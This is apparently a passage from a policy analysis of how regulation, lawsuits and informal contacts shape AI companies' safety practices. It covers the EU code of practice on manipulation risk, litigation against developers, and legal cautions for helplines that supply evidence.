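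Laws can also change companies' written policies on risk. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The EU then published a code of practice for general-purpose models, which names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most powerful models must assess. Nearly 1,000 participants, including civil-society groups, took part in drafting it. OpenAI signed the code, and a year after the company dropped persuasion, harmful manipulation appeared in its legal framework. Outsiders can trace this change to the code, but not to any one group's comment.

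Lawsuits could instead make companies more guarded, and there are good reasons to expect this. The November complaint used executives' frankest warnings as evidence against them, and a lawyer reading it would advise them to say less. Cooperating on safety is also legally risky. A September lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow down (ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)), so a company could reasonably expect to be sued whether it speeds up or slows down.

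There is less evidence that companies have closed their informal channels. Common Sense Media signed the Senate letter three weeks before it published its harsh review of ChatGPT for Teens, yet OpenAI responded to the draft and corrected a help page. OpenAI also announced its four embedded assessors four days after the nonprofits sued, though it must have negotiated the terms earlier. A company would find it awkward to ignore such prominent organisations. A helpline that relies on one friendly contact has more to lose, since the company's lawyers might tell that person to stop replying.

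The successful examples mostly involve a specific failure that hurt someone. Lawsuits that seek to halt AI development have no record of success yet. A charity can apply some of this legal pressure without suing, because a dated letter describing a fault makes it hard for the developer to claim later that it didn't know.

Before a helpline joins a lawsuit or supplies evidence for one, it should ask a lawyer what the other side could demand from it. OpenAI subpoenaed groups that were not suing it, and a helpline's files contain confidential accounts from people in crisis.
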